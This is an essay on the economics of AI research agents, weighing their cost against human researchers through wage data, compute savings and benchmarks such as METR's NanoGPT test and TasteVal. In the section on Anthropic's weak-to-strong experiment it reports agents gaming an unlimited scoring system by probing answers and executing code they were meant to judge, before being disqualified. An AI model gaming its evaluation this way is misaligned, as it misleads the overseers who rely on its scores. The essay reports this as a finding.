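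The example assumes part of its conclusion, because it supposes that very good researchers all notice the same things. If they noticed different things, a few of them together might match the star. Epoch AI also applies the apple-picking model to human researchers. If each one searches independently and finds 30 percent of the remaining ideas, the first finds 30 percent of the total, the second 21 percent, the third about 15 percent and the tenth about 1 percent. Additional copies keep some value in this version, but their value still falls quickly.

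The real gap in quality between star and ordinary researchers is unknown. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure it, and existing tests use small, isolated problems rather than large projects with fuzzy goals and many collaborators. The gap could be wide in some skills, such as changing many parts of a training run at once on intuition, and narrow in others. A hundredfold gap in pay is compatible with a much smaller gap in quality, so forecasts that treat a copy of a star researcher as a hundred ordinary researchers need evidence other than pay.

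Star researchers are also paid for knowledge that a copy of their skill wouldn't provide, such as the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, describes companies hiring researchers to get training "recipes", which cover how large to make the model, how to mix the data, which tricks matter, and what has already failed. An agent trained by a lab might know that lab's recipe very well, but it won't know a rival's.

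Part of a star researcher's pay is also defensive. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, argues that employers bid according to what they would lose if a competitor got the person. Hiring someone away from a rival helps the employer and hurts the rival, and in a race both may be worth paying for. Starting another instance of an agent doesn't take anyone away from a rival, so any estimate of what the agent is worth should exclude this part of a star's pay.

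### When the next hire costs more than the wage

For ordinary skilled researchers, pay probably understates what their work is worth. Labs can't hire as many as they want at the going rate. If they could, they would keep hiring until another researcher was worth no more than the wage. A recruiter quoted by 이 estimates that only 1,000 people in the world, or 2,000 at most, can both build a large foundation model and deploy it. Labs can't quickly increase that number by spending more, because people learn the work by training very large models and few companies have the chips to let them.

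Meta's experience shows how hard it is to expand a research staff by hiring. By one count cited by 宁明亮Seerning, the company hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, a net loss of seven.

A high offer to one person can also raise everyone else's pay. Imagine a lab that pays 100 researchers $1 million a year each and has to offer $1.1 million to attract one more. If the existing staff then demand the same, the new hire costs $1.1 million plus 100 raises of $100,000, or $11.1 million a year. The lab might therefore turn down a researcher whose work would be worth $5 million a year. It could still gain by paying up to $5 million a year, or $2,500 per human-equivalent hour, for an agent that did the same work, because paying for the agent doesn't lead to raises for the staff.

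Real labs negotiate with people one at a time, so the extra cost is usually smaller than this. But OpenAI faced a similar cost in 2025. After Meta hired away more than 20 employees, OpenAI gave one-time bonuses, some worth millions, to people who stayed, TechSpot reports.

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta's huge offers to researchers were real and called them cheap compared with the value the business creates. He didn't publish a calculation, and value to a lab isn't the same as value to the world. Epoch AI compares the race between labs with high-frequency trading, where firms spend enormous sums to be slightly faster than each other, with almost no benefit to society. But only the value to the lab matters for whether it would pay for an expensive agent.

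So an hour of ordinary research work may well be worth more than the roughly $850 that OpenAI pays for an average employee's hour, while an hour from a copied star researcher may be worth much less than $15,000. Wages can't give a more precise estimate.

Revenue per employee doesn't help much in valuing a researcher's work either. Anthropic's was $6.6 million over the 12 months to September 2026, up from $1.4 million the year before, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That is $3,300 per working hour, but it includes everything the chips and earlier research earned. It is also an average, so it doesn't show what the company would gain from one more researcher.

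### Valuing a discovery by the compute it saves

A more direct method starts with what the research changes. Suppose a discovery lets a lab get the same results with a share *g* less compute. If the lab spends *C* dollars a year on the compute that the discovery affects, then

annual value = *g* × *C*

A 1 percent saving on a $10 billion bill is worth 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million a year.

A bill of that size is realistic. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reports that OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion and that close to half went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Some of those payments may not have been for compute, but 1 percent of them would still be more than $150 million.

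A researcher who costs $2 million a year can cover that by saving 0.02 percent of a $10 billion annual compute bill, and one who costs $30 million can do so by saving 0.3 percent. If the bill were $1 billion, the second researcher would have to save 3 percent, so growing compute budgets may explain a good deal of the rise in pay since 2014. Larger budgets could push pay higher still. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity, and a 1 percent saving on that would be worth about $1 billion a year.

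The choice of *C* makes a big difference because few discoveries affect the whole bill. In the first half of 2026, a 1 percent saving on serving customers would have been worth about $24 million to Anthropic. The same saving on all training, research and internal use would have been worth at least $59 million. A trick that speeds up only one stage of training applies to an even smaller bill. METR estimates that the human labour behind a 1 percent speed-up cost about $2,500 in a contest to train one very small model, but cutting a frontier lab's whole bill by 1 percent would cost more.

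A lab would usually keep all its chips running and use the freed capacity to train a better model or serve more customers, rather than keeping the savings as cash. *g* × *C* is then what it would have had to pay for the extra capacity, which may be worth more than that. If a lab frees $100 million of chips and sells their output at Anthropic's average rate, it takes in about $680 million. About $550 million is left after partner fees and marketing, using Tom's Hardware's figures. This applies the opportunity cost calculation for an agent's chips to chips that are freed, so the same caution about relying on an average applies.

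Several things reduce a discovery's value to a lab. The lab benefits only until it would have had the idea anyway. If a rival would have published the same trick six months later, the discovery is worth half a year's savings, or $50 million in the example. Ideas travel quickly between AI companies. 华尔街见闻 reports that some candidates describe their team's methods to competitors during job interviews. Once every lab has the trick, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers.

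Gains also overlap. Ten independent 10 percent savings together cut the bill by 65 percent, not 100, because each applies only to what the others have left. Savings often aren't independent. If two researchers find different ways to remove the same wasted step, the second contribution saves nothing.

Most importantly, a lot of research fails. Contributors to the small-model contest told METR that most of their time went into ideas that didn't work, and one spent about 20 hours on dead ends around a single contribution. Any estimate of value per hour has to divide the value of the successes by all the hours worked, including those spent on failures.

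Suppose a project takes one researcher 500 hours and has a one in twenty chance of saving 1 percent of a $10 billion bill. Half of the gain overlaps with other people's work, and rivals would have published the idea a year later. The expected value is

0.05 × 0.5 × $100 million = $2.5 million

or $5,000 an hour, before paying for any experiments. If the chance of success is one in two hundred, the same work is worth $500 an hour, less than OpenAI's average employee costs. If rivals would also have published after six months instead of a year, it is worth $250. These inputs are invented, and small changes to them move the answer more than any argument about wages does.

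The formula also leaves out the value of useful negative results and of work that makes a model safer, or better in ways that more compute wouldn't have. At the Chinese companies 华尔街见闻 describes, a single full training experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan or even more than 100 million, so choosing the wrong direction can waste far more than several researchers earn in a year. A researcher who shows cheaply that a planned run would fail saves the lab the cost of that run, even though the compute needed per unit of training stays the same.

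## Who achieves more for the same money, agents or researchers?

To learn whether a lab should spend its next $10,000 on an agent or a researcher, someone has to give both the same problem and record how far each gets for the money. Prices and salaries alone aren't enough. Two older benchmarks did part of this by comparing people and agents as their time or spending grew. RE-Bench (2024) is a set of AI research-engineering tasks, and PaperBench (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce published papers. In both, the agents did better on small budgets and fell behind on large ones.

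In July 2026, METR used that crossing point to define an expenditure horizon, the budget above which a person achieves more than an agent for the same money. METR's budgets include the cost of experiment compute, which RE-Bench's spending curves left out.

### METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR ran its test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 90 seconds. The model is tiny by frontier standards, but some of the ideas have spread to larger models. For example, the developers of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, adopted a training method from the contest called Muon.

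To estimate what progress costs in human labour, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8 percent, or roughly 14 hours per 1 percent. METR also had Opus 4.6 estimate the hours from the code and discussion behind the records. Its estimates were too low for the six records METR could check, so METR multiplied them by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1 percent. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

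This number is rough. One of the six records took 5 hours and gained 1.3 percent, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3 percent. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR did not count. Spread over his 18 records, that comes to 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours that the six records took. His real cost per record may therefore have been about twice what METR counted. His chip bill for all 18 records was about $3,000, which is small by comparison.

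METR then started six models from a record set in March 2026. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100s for its experiments. Agents often declare themselves finished early, so METR's software prompted them to continue. Afterwards METR timed the most promising solutions again, more than 40 times each, because training times vary and an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster only by chance.

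GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real speed-up of about 1.5 percent and a horizon of $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of human work at METR's rate. GPT-5.5 had a real speed-up of about 1 percent and a horizon of $2,300.

Beyond the horizon, the agents achieved less than people for the same money. If Opus 4.8 used its whole $10,000, each 1 percent of speed-up cost about $6,700, compared with $2,500 for people. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks the agents used their chips wastefully, but it doesn't expect a more efficient setup to change the horizon much. People could achieve a 1.5 percent speed-up for $3,750, so if Opus 4.8 can't do better than that, its horizon couldn't exceed $3,750 even if its search were free.

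METR also asked the contest's maintainer which changes he would accept. These are the main ones, with speed-ups from the agents' own timings, which add up to more than METR's retimed totals:

| Change | Agent | Speed-up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the training schedule and give more of it to long texts | Opus 4.8 | 0.6–0.8% | Accept, good |
| Let the model look back over less text in the last stage | Opus 4.8 | 0.6% | Accept, but less general |
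| Train past the schedule's end until the model hits the target | Opus 4.8 | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| Average the output layer's weights for the final check | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Accept, good |
| Load the training data more efficiently | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Accept, good |
| Freeze part of the model just before the target | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |

He would accept roughly 70 percent of the ideas, but those account for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. He called the data-loading change the "coolest one" and most of the rest parameter tweaking, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. If the lab counts only acceptable changes, Opus 4.8 delivered a speed-up of about 0.9 percent, which people would have found for about $2,250.

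All of this depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. METR recalculated the horizons for two other values:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

(The $14,400 is more than METR budgeted for a run, so it presumably involves extending the curve.)

A frontier lab might belong below the bottom row. At OpenAI's average of roughly $850 an hour for salary and stock, 16 hours of work costs $13,600. The 0.9 percent that the maintainer would accept from Opus 4.8 would then cost over $12,000 in human labour, so the agent would be cheaper even at $10,000. This assumes that the lab's researcher works no faster than a contest volunteer, though the researcher probably does. Still, an agent can cost more than a $150-an-hour worker for the same result and less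 than the researchers a lab employs.

An agent that fails this replacement test could still pass the added-value test, since a 1 percent speed-up to a $100 million training stage would be worth far more than $6,700. But the speed-up would have to carry over to the lab's own models, and the maintainer thought most of the agents' changes would be less useful on other models.

### Why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain

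Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, put METR's apple-picking model into a formula. Their agent is a cheap robot that picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree. The share of apples still on the tree is

λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of improvements that agents can find, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds the remaining improvements. Spending on agents shrinks only the first term of the formula, while spending on people shrinks both terms.

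Suppose the agent can reach 20 percent of the improvements, with r_A = 0.5 and r_H = 0.05 per $1,000. On the lower branches it is ten times as fast as a person for the same money. If each works alone, they find these shares of all the improvements:

| Budget | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| $2,000 | 12.6% | 9.5% |
| $4,000 | 17.3% | 18.1% |
| $8,000 | 19.6% | 33.0% |

The agent finds 12.6 percent of the improvements with its first $2,000 and only 4.7 percent with its next $2,000. The person catches up at about $3,700, which is the agent's expenditure horizon.

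A lab that can use both should switch to the person well before that. It should stop running the agent once another dollar spent on a person would find more, which happens when

x_A = (1 / r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)]

In the example this comes to $1,622, by which point the agent has found 11.1 percent of the improvements. A person would have needed $2,356 to find as many, so the agent has saved the lab $734, which METR calls the "cost saving". This is much smaller than the $3,700 expenditure horizon, because at the horizon a person would have got equally far for the same money and the agent has saved nothing. A lab that treats the horizon as the agent's value will therefore overestimate that value.

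The model also predicts that an agent gives a one-time jump. Once it has made the easier improvements, people continue at their old rate until a more capable agent arrives. Cunningham and Shetty guess that agents in March 2026 could advance a frontier algorithm by about a week of professional work before stalling, though elsewhere in the same piece they say about a month. Opus 4.8's 22 hours on the speedrun is less than either estimate, possibly because earlier AI agents had already contributed to the code it started from.

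A lab with ten instances would therefore get more from them by assigning them to ten different problems than to one. But the model treats search as random, although both people and agents learn from what they have tried. It also assumes that human discoveries don't create new easy improvements, although a new architecture usually has settings that an agent could tune. And it assumes that people and agents work separately, while in practice a researcher working with an agent may do better than either alone. METR would like to measure that combination but hasn't done so.

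A lab that puts more money into a single problem has to choose between one long run and several short ones. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark of agents that make AI software run faster, compared the two with equal chip time. One long run won nine of twelve comparisons, including all four on whole systems. On single operations, the best of four short runs reached 102.6 percent of the long run's performance. Starting over seems to help when an agent mainly needs a lucky first idea, while a long run seems to help when it has to understand a complicated system. The better choice also depended on the model. OpenAI's Astra did better with long runs on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on three.

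### Anthropic's $18,000 experiment

An experiment at Anthropic gave agents a much more impressive result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Its measure is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

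(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The student's best possible performance is what it achieves when it trains on correct answers. A method scores 1 if the student reaches that level and 0 if the student does no better than its teacher.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days. Their 800 agent-hours cost about $18,000 in tokens and compute, or about $22 per agent-hour. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, their 112 hours would cost $16,800 at METR's rate, not counting the cost of their experiments. The agents therefore seem to have recovered about four times as much of the gap for similar money.

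But the researchers and the agents had different jobs. The researchers tuned existing methods to provide a baseline, while the agents started with working code for those baselines and could invent any method they liked. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they wanted. Two good researchers with the same freedom and a target to beat might have got well past 23 percent.

People also chose the problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the team deliberately picked one unusually well suited to automation, because it has a single objective measure of success. The team also gave each agent a different starting direction, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had. Copies of one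 model evidently tend to pursue similar ideas, and in this case a vague hint from a person was enough to get them to try different ones.

Unlimited scoring let the agents cheat, too. One trick was to learn the correct answer by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score rose. On a coding version of the task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified such entries, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

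The agents' best method carried over to new subjects. It recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, where the result was about twice the human baseline. Another of the agents' top methods recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made coding results worse.

In the test that matters most to a lab, the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and scores rose by only half a point, which was within the noise. The announcement calls this the agents' most effective method. But according to the technical write-up by Wen and colleagues, it had recovered 78 percent of the gap in the original experiment, so the method that recovered 97 percent still hasn't been tested on the production system. The team suspects that its simple way of getting judgments from Sonnet 4 was to blame, which is plausible. So far, though,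 the $18,000 has produced a striking result on two small models but no measured gain on a product. A lab could afford many attempts at that price, provided it can tell cheaply which results will carry over to its products.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later project by Anthropic's Fellows Program, compared agents with a larger group of people. The agents designed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to come up with methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the researchers' methods, and also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point didn't improve their results.

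This is better evidence than a comparison with two people tuning old methods, and the larger models make it less likely that the agents had only found quirks of one small model. The 28 researchers were still at a disadvantage, because they developed one-shot methods while the agents could test and revise theirs, and the study compares the agents' best methods rather than typical ones. A lab that wanted the researchers' best work would have given them the means to test their ideas too. At METR's rate, all their time would have cost at most $33,600.

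### Newer models and fresh problems

The most careful comparison so far is *TasteVal*, a benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) of P-Zero Research. It has eight new problems on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and it tests models newer than any in METR's study. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to read up on the field before they started. Each person or model only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate agent running Opus 4.8 wrote all the code, so the comparison doesn't depend on how fast anyone can program. Every attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100.

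The benchmark's main measure is the chip time the best expert on a task needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it needed less than half as much chip time as the best expert. An average Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282, including chips and the coding agent, while an average expert attempt cost $9,123, with the expert's time at $119 an hour. The human baseline is the best of about three attempts per task, so a lab would have had to pay about $27,000 per task to get it.

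On a typical task of this kind, the expenditure horizon must be well above the $3,300 that METR found on NanoGPT. There may be no horizon at all, since METR expects that agents will eventually stay ahead of people on some problems however much is spent. But eight tasks is a small sample, and results varied widely between them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 2.3 runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

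Much of the difference from METR's result probably comes from the model. On the same benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, slightly worse than the best experts. Since December 2025, the speed at which the leading models reach a given score has doubled about every three months, while their final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months. The newer models therefore offer more to a lab that needs a fixed improvement soon than to a lab that wants the best possible result.

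The state of the problem probably matters as much. METR's agents were trying to improve code that people had already spent an estimated 1,650 hours optimising. The new tasks had no such history, so plenty of easy improvements were left for both sides. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the agents' final submissions by originality, and none contained a truly new component. None of the human submissions did either. Most of them, 72 percent, combined known techniques. The experts therefore lost at finding easy improvements, where the apple-picking model predicts that agents will win. The benchmark reveals little about how agents compare with a researcher who spends six months inventing something like Muon.

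Later models have also attempted a version of the NanoGPT contest. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs on the optimizer speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds. The baseline takes 3,290 steps, and the best human entry takes 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82 percent of the gap between the two. Opus 5 closed 54 percent and Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent.

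Some of Fable 5's lead came from running for 8.7 days, while the other two models stopped after about three. But the newer models were already well ahead after 24 hours, when Fable 5 had closed 41 percent of the gap and Opus 5 36 percent, compared with 16 percent for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 went on to double its first day's gain, so it didn't stall as early as METR's agents seemed to. Prime Intellect gives no dollar costs, however, so we can't calculate an expenditure horizon from its results. The models may also have memorized human records from their training data. METR discarded a set of its own runs for this reason, after Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements".

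### Research without a score

In all of these contests, the agent could measure its progress. Researchers often can't, and have to decide what would count as progress. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by withholding the scoring method on four of their tasks. Opus 5.0's average score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The test also understates how the models compare with the experts, who had scores available when they worked. Still, a drop of this size would take Opus 5.0 from slightly better than the best experts to clearly worse.

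The agents had a related weakness even when they could see their scores. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. This does limited damage on a benchmark, because a final test exposes lucky results, but a lab that acted on one could waste a large training run.

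Agents failed most clearly when researchers gave them a whole research question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a team from Princeton University and other institutions gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers written for the NeurIPS conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors, who judged the results, rejected both. The team repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

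Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors might have been inclined to prefer their own approach. But they knew the questions better than any outside reviewer would, and a blind reviewer might have accepted work that looked competent but didn't answer them. The test also doesn't estimate how much the agents' work was worth. Agents working under a researcher's direction could have saved a lot of money if the same engineering would have taken the researcher weeks, but they were worth nothing as replacements for the researcher.

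Results inside a frontier lab seem similar. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the findings, said METR had also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can't check how METR reached these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

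## What must be paid for besides the agent's own inference?

Tokens were the smaller part of the bill in METR's NanoGPT test, where experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. A lab that puts agents on its own research also needs people to direct and check them, and it bears the cost when something goes wrong. For each human-equivalent hour, it pays for

inference + experiments + supervision + expected losses from incidents

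The reference prices of $20, $200 and $2,000 cover only inference.

### Experiment compute per researcher

Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spend more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. The estimate is based on documents that investors saw that September, so it includes some projections.

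The final training runs for the models OpenAI released took 9.6 percent of the $5 billion, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models, among other things. Final runs also took a minority of the research compute at two far smaller companies, Z.ai (12.3 percent) and MiniMax (22.6 percent).

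Epoch AI projects about $9 billion for 2025. If a tenth of that again went to final runs, $8.1 billion was left, or about $2 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees. That is $1,000 per working hour, more than the $850 or so that an average employee cost in salary and stock. Many employees don't do research, though. If a third do, which is a guess, the figure rises to about $3,000 per researcher-hour.

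Some of the $8.1 billion should be subtracted because it covers making synthetic data, which isn't an experiment. But the projection may have been too low. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year* puts research and development spending in 2025 at about $19 billion. Even if that included every employee's pay, around $12 billion would be left for compute and other research costs.

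Anthropic seems to be in the same range. Its compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, over the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, with $9.8 billion in the third quarter. If two-thirds of the third-quarter spending went to training, research and internal use, as in the first half of the year, the company spent about $1.2 million per employee in three months, or roughly $2,500 per working hour. This figure includes final training runs, but it is averaged over all staff, not just researchers.

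A reasonable working figure for the chips used in experiments is $2,000 per researcher-hour, though it could easily be off by a factor of two. An agent that does an hour of a researcher's work and runs the same experiments uses that $2,000 of chips on top of its inference. If the inference costs $200 instead of $20, the total cost rises by only 9 percent.

Much of a researcher's work needs far less than this. Fixing broken code might need almost no experiment compute, while testing a new architecture could need a great deal. AI 2027 forecast that a leading company would use 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 percent, or 3.5 to 7 times as much, for their experiments. An agent that costs ten times as much to run doesn't need ten times as many experiments, so that ratio shouldn't be applied to a very expensive agent.

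The replacement test can leave out most of this cost because the person would have run experiments too, but the added-value test must include all of it because extra work means extra experiments.

### If chips are the bottleneck

A lab with more good ideas than it has chips to test has a reason not to buy expensive agents, because another researcher, human or AI, would mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested. OpenAI calls compute a gating factor for progress and expects that it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

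How much this matters depends on how well labour can stand in for compute. Economists often describe this with a production function of constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort, K is research compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity, σ, measures how readily a lab swaps one input for the other when prices change. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab with an elasticity of 1 doubles its compute per researcher. With an elasticity of 0, the lab keeps compute per researcher the same, because each researcher needs a fixed amount and has no use for more. The inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits effective research effort.

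Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute in raw operations, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour and compute were strong substitutes. When they measured it as the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model, the elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

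The answers differ because frontier models kept growing. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought so much more of it that they seemed to be replacing labour with compute. But the price of a frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which is what we would expect if researchers couldn't do without them.

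Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Together they rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which makes a close fit almost inevitable. If only final runs count as training, Denain and Wu's figures suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on training, rather than a third as much.

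The first estimate uses somewhat better data but also has a problem. Adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

For a handful of agents, the disagreement matters less than it seems to. Take a lab with 1,000 researchers, where labour and compute start out equally important. The ten instances from the first section do the work of 168 people. The table compares their effect with that of a much larger AI workforce, if the amount of experiment compute stays the same:

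| Elasticity | 168 extra workers | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 8% more research | 4.6 times as much | 35 times as much |
| 1 | 8% more | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 8% more | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.1 | 5% more | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI could improve itself explosively without more chips, and the elasticity is decisive for that question. But it hardly matters in the column for 168 workers unless it is very close to zero. An elasticity of exactly zero is hard to believe for a whole research organisation, since it would mean that better thinking never makes an experiment unnecessary.

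For a handful of copies, labour's starting share of research spending matters more. At $850 of pay and $2,000 of chips per hour, that share is about 30 percent. With an elasticity of 1, the 168 workers would then add about 5 percent to the lab's research effort instead of 8. The gain would be even smaller if the new workers duplicated each other's work. Some economic models include a "stepping-on-toes" parameter for this duplication. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes one but leaves out experiment compute.

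A lab already running thousands of agents is further to the right in the table. If its elasticity is low, ten more could add almost nothing.

### Better experiments from the same chips

The usual reply to the bottleneck objection is that researchers choose and design experiments as well as using them, and better choices get more knowledge out of the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu's second model has a place for this. The number of useful experiments is

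E = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x is the gain from learning from small experiments instead of full-sized ones. If a run a thousandth of the size of the final one predicts its result accurately, x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu hold x fixed. But an agent that found a way to raise it from 1,000 to 2,000 would do as much good as doubling the lab's research chips, even if the elasticity were zero.

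Expensive experiments make good advice valuable. If a researcher spends $2,000 on experiments per hour of work, an agent that helps the researcher learn just as much with a tenth less spending saves $200 an hour. If it does the same for ten researchers at once, it saves $2,000 an hour.

It is less clear whether agents can give advice that good. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much chip time as the best expert to reach the same score, but those problems used a single chip and known techniques were enough to do well on them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test on real research sessions. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, then showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.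 It preferred Opus 4.5's step 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time.

This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because in every case the researcher's choice had room for improvement. A lab doesn't know in advance which choices could be improved, and an agent that objected at every step might cause some detours while preventing others.

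An agent can also get more from the chips by keeping them busy. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use hardware less efficiently than final training runs, because jobs fail, people stop to debug them, and chips sit idle between runs. An agent can restart a failed job at any hour. If it raises the share of time that experiment chips spend doing useful work from, say, 60 to 66 percent, the lab gets 10 percent more experiments for the same money. This takes diligence more than research taste, so today's agents may already be good at it.

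OpenAI's data are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and the rise accompanied heavier use of agents. But OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown a lot, and the number of experiments doesn't show whether they were worth running.

Comparisons between companies give the reply only weak support. A company behind the frontier can learn from others what works, so it should need fewer experiments and put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's final-run share of 22.6 percent fits this, but Z.ai's 12.3 percent is close to OpenAI's. Leaving out the training of MiniMax's video models also lowers its share to about 12 percent, which Denain and Wu consider a lower bound.

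The gains must also have a limit, because some problems appear only in large training runs, and a lab has to pay for at least one such run to find them. Even so, a lab short of chips should pay more for an agent with better judgement, and much less for additional copies that mainly generate more things to test.

### The people who direct and check

Extra agents can use up human labour as well as chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if a lab increases its inference much faster than its human labour, each further unit of inference is worth less to research.

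OpenAI found that people had to intervene in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, which is the most direct evidence of how much help agents still need. The analysis covers only tasks that an AI classifier judged to have a clear outcome, and the unclear ones may well have taken people the longest to check. OpenAI also doesn't report how long the interventions lasted, which a lab needs to know to estimate their cost.

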